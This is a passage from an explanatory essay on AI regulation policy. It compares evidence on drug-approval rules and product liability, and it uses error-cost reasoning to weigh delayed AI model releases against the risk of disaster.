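The best-known evidence against approval rules is the economist Sam Peltzman's 1973 study of the 1962 law that required companies to prove their drugs worked. Peltzman used earlier trends to estimate how many new drugs would have appeared without the law. Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, reports the result as a fall from 41 new drugs a year to 16, with a net cost to patients similar to a 5% to 10% tax on prescriptions. Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, breaks down that net cost. Each year, patients saved about $100 million on ineffective drugs, but lost $300 million to $400 million from having fewer drugs and less information, and another $50 million from weaker competition.

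Critics accept that new drugs became scarcer but dispute the cause. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas object that Peltzman blamed the law for the whole shortfall. Companies might already have made the easier discoveries in the 1950s, the thalidomide disaster might have made companies and doctors more cautious, and scientific advances might have led to more expensive tests anyway. Grabowski and colleagues compared America with Britain, where companies were similar but the rules were different. Peltzman had made a simpler comparison of the two countries and found that American introductions fell 54% relative to British ones. That suggests the law mattered a good deal, since British companies faced the same scientific problems and thalidomide had been on sale in Britain.

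Grabowski and colleagues found little support for the FDA's first defence, that the missing drugs were mostly unimportant. New drugs introduced from 1957 to 1961 made up 20% of prescription drug sales at the end of that period, compared with 5.5% for those introduced from 1967 to 1971.

Peltzman's figures are less relevant to AI than opponents of approval suggest. Before 1962, companies already had to show that new drugs were safe. The law passed that year added a requirement to show that they worked, and few people want AI developers to prove that a chatbot is useful. The comparison is still partly relevant, because the law also slowed companies down by tightening control over human trials and ending automatic approval, and an AI regulator might impose similar delays. Peltzman tried to weigh drug disasters against delayed cures, but Seidman calls that part of his analysis highly speculative.

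Mulligan defends Peltzman's general approach with more recent evidence that faster approval of COVID-19 vaccines improved health and helped the whole economy recover. Mulligan adds that patients waiting for approved treatments often turn to unregulated ones that may be unsafe. Similarly, if a regulator held back a well-tested chatbot, its users could switch to an open model with no safeguards.

The error-cost formula can also justify a looser standard for approval. Drug trials usually allow a 2.5% chance that an ineffective treatment will appear to work. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* cites a calculation that the limit for pancreatic cancer should be between 23.9% and 27.8%, because dying patients lose much more from missing a good drug than from trying a useless one. That reasoning depends on the same patients bearing both risks. It would not justify an AI release that benefited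 its users while exposing other people to the risk of a pandemic.

### How far the evidence applies to AI

The liability studies mostly concern harms that a large company can pay for. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion could spend $1 billion to cut the risk of a $1 trillion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. This would reduce the public's expected loss by $5 billion but the developer's by only $0.25 billion, because the developer can't lose more than it owns. It would therefore have no financial reason to spend the money. Making the case easier to prove would not change this, because even a certain defeat in court could take only $50 billion from the developer. Compulsory insurance would help only up to the amount insurers would cover. Evidence that lawsuits made medical devices safer is therefore a reason to rely on lawsuits for injuries like Anna's, but not for disasters.

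Ordinary harms raise a different problem, because the people a chatbot helps don't appear in court. Suppose its free medical answers are worth $50 million to users and earn the developer $5 million, but cause $10 million in injuries. A developer that had to pay for every injury would withdraw the answers, and the public would lose $45 million overall. If only a fifth of the injured people could prove their cases, the developer would pay about $2 million and keep the answers. The difficulty of proving harm can therefore protect useful and harmful products alike.

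Regulators have more reason to fear approving a harmful product than delaying a useful one. It is easier to identify the victims of a drug that the FDA should have refused than the patients who died because nobody developed a drug they needed. An AI regulator would probably also worry more about the harm it could be blamed for, so people who fear lost benefits have good reason to want it to publish estimates of what delay would forgo.

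One argument against strict domestic rules is that they help foreign rivals take over the industry. Galasso and Luo quote the economist Michael Porter, who wrote in 1990 that American product liability was "so extreme and uncertain as to retard innovation", and they report that European businesses made a similar case against the EU's new directive. Foreign competition can raise the threshold in the error-cost formula. In the earlier example, delay cost $10 billion and disaster $1 trillion, so the threshold was about 1%. If there is a 90% chance that a foreign company will cause the same disaster anyway, a domestic restriction prevents only a tenth of the expected harm, and the threshold rises to about 9% (10/110). If losing the lead also raises the cost of delay to $50 billion, the threshold rises to 33% (50/150).

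Those figures depend on the foreign model being just as dangerous and arriving soon, which supporters of the argument need to show. Countries can also apply their rules to everyone who sells there, as the EU's directive does by making importers liable. That works reasonably well for a chatbot sold to someone like Anna, but it can't stop a model released abroad from helping somebody make a virus. The argument is therefore strongest for catastrophic risks, where it gives governments reason both to agree on common rules and to hesitate before acting alone.

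People who fear irreversible harm add that a regulator can end an unnecessary delay, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Delay can also do irreversible harm, because some patients will die waiting for treatments that AI might have helped discover sooner. Counting the loss of all future generations doesn't resolve the disagreement, because it could push the threshold for acceptable risk so close to zero that no developer could meet it.

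Two people can agree that a model has a 2% chance of causing a disaster and still disagree about releasing it. If one thinks the disaster would be 100 times as bad as delaying the release, the highest acceptable risk is about 1%, and the release should wait. If the other thinks it would be 20 times as bad, the highest acceptable risk is about 5%, and the developer should be free to release the model.
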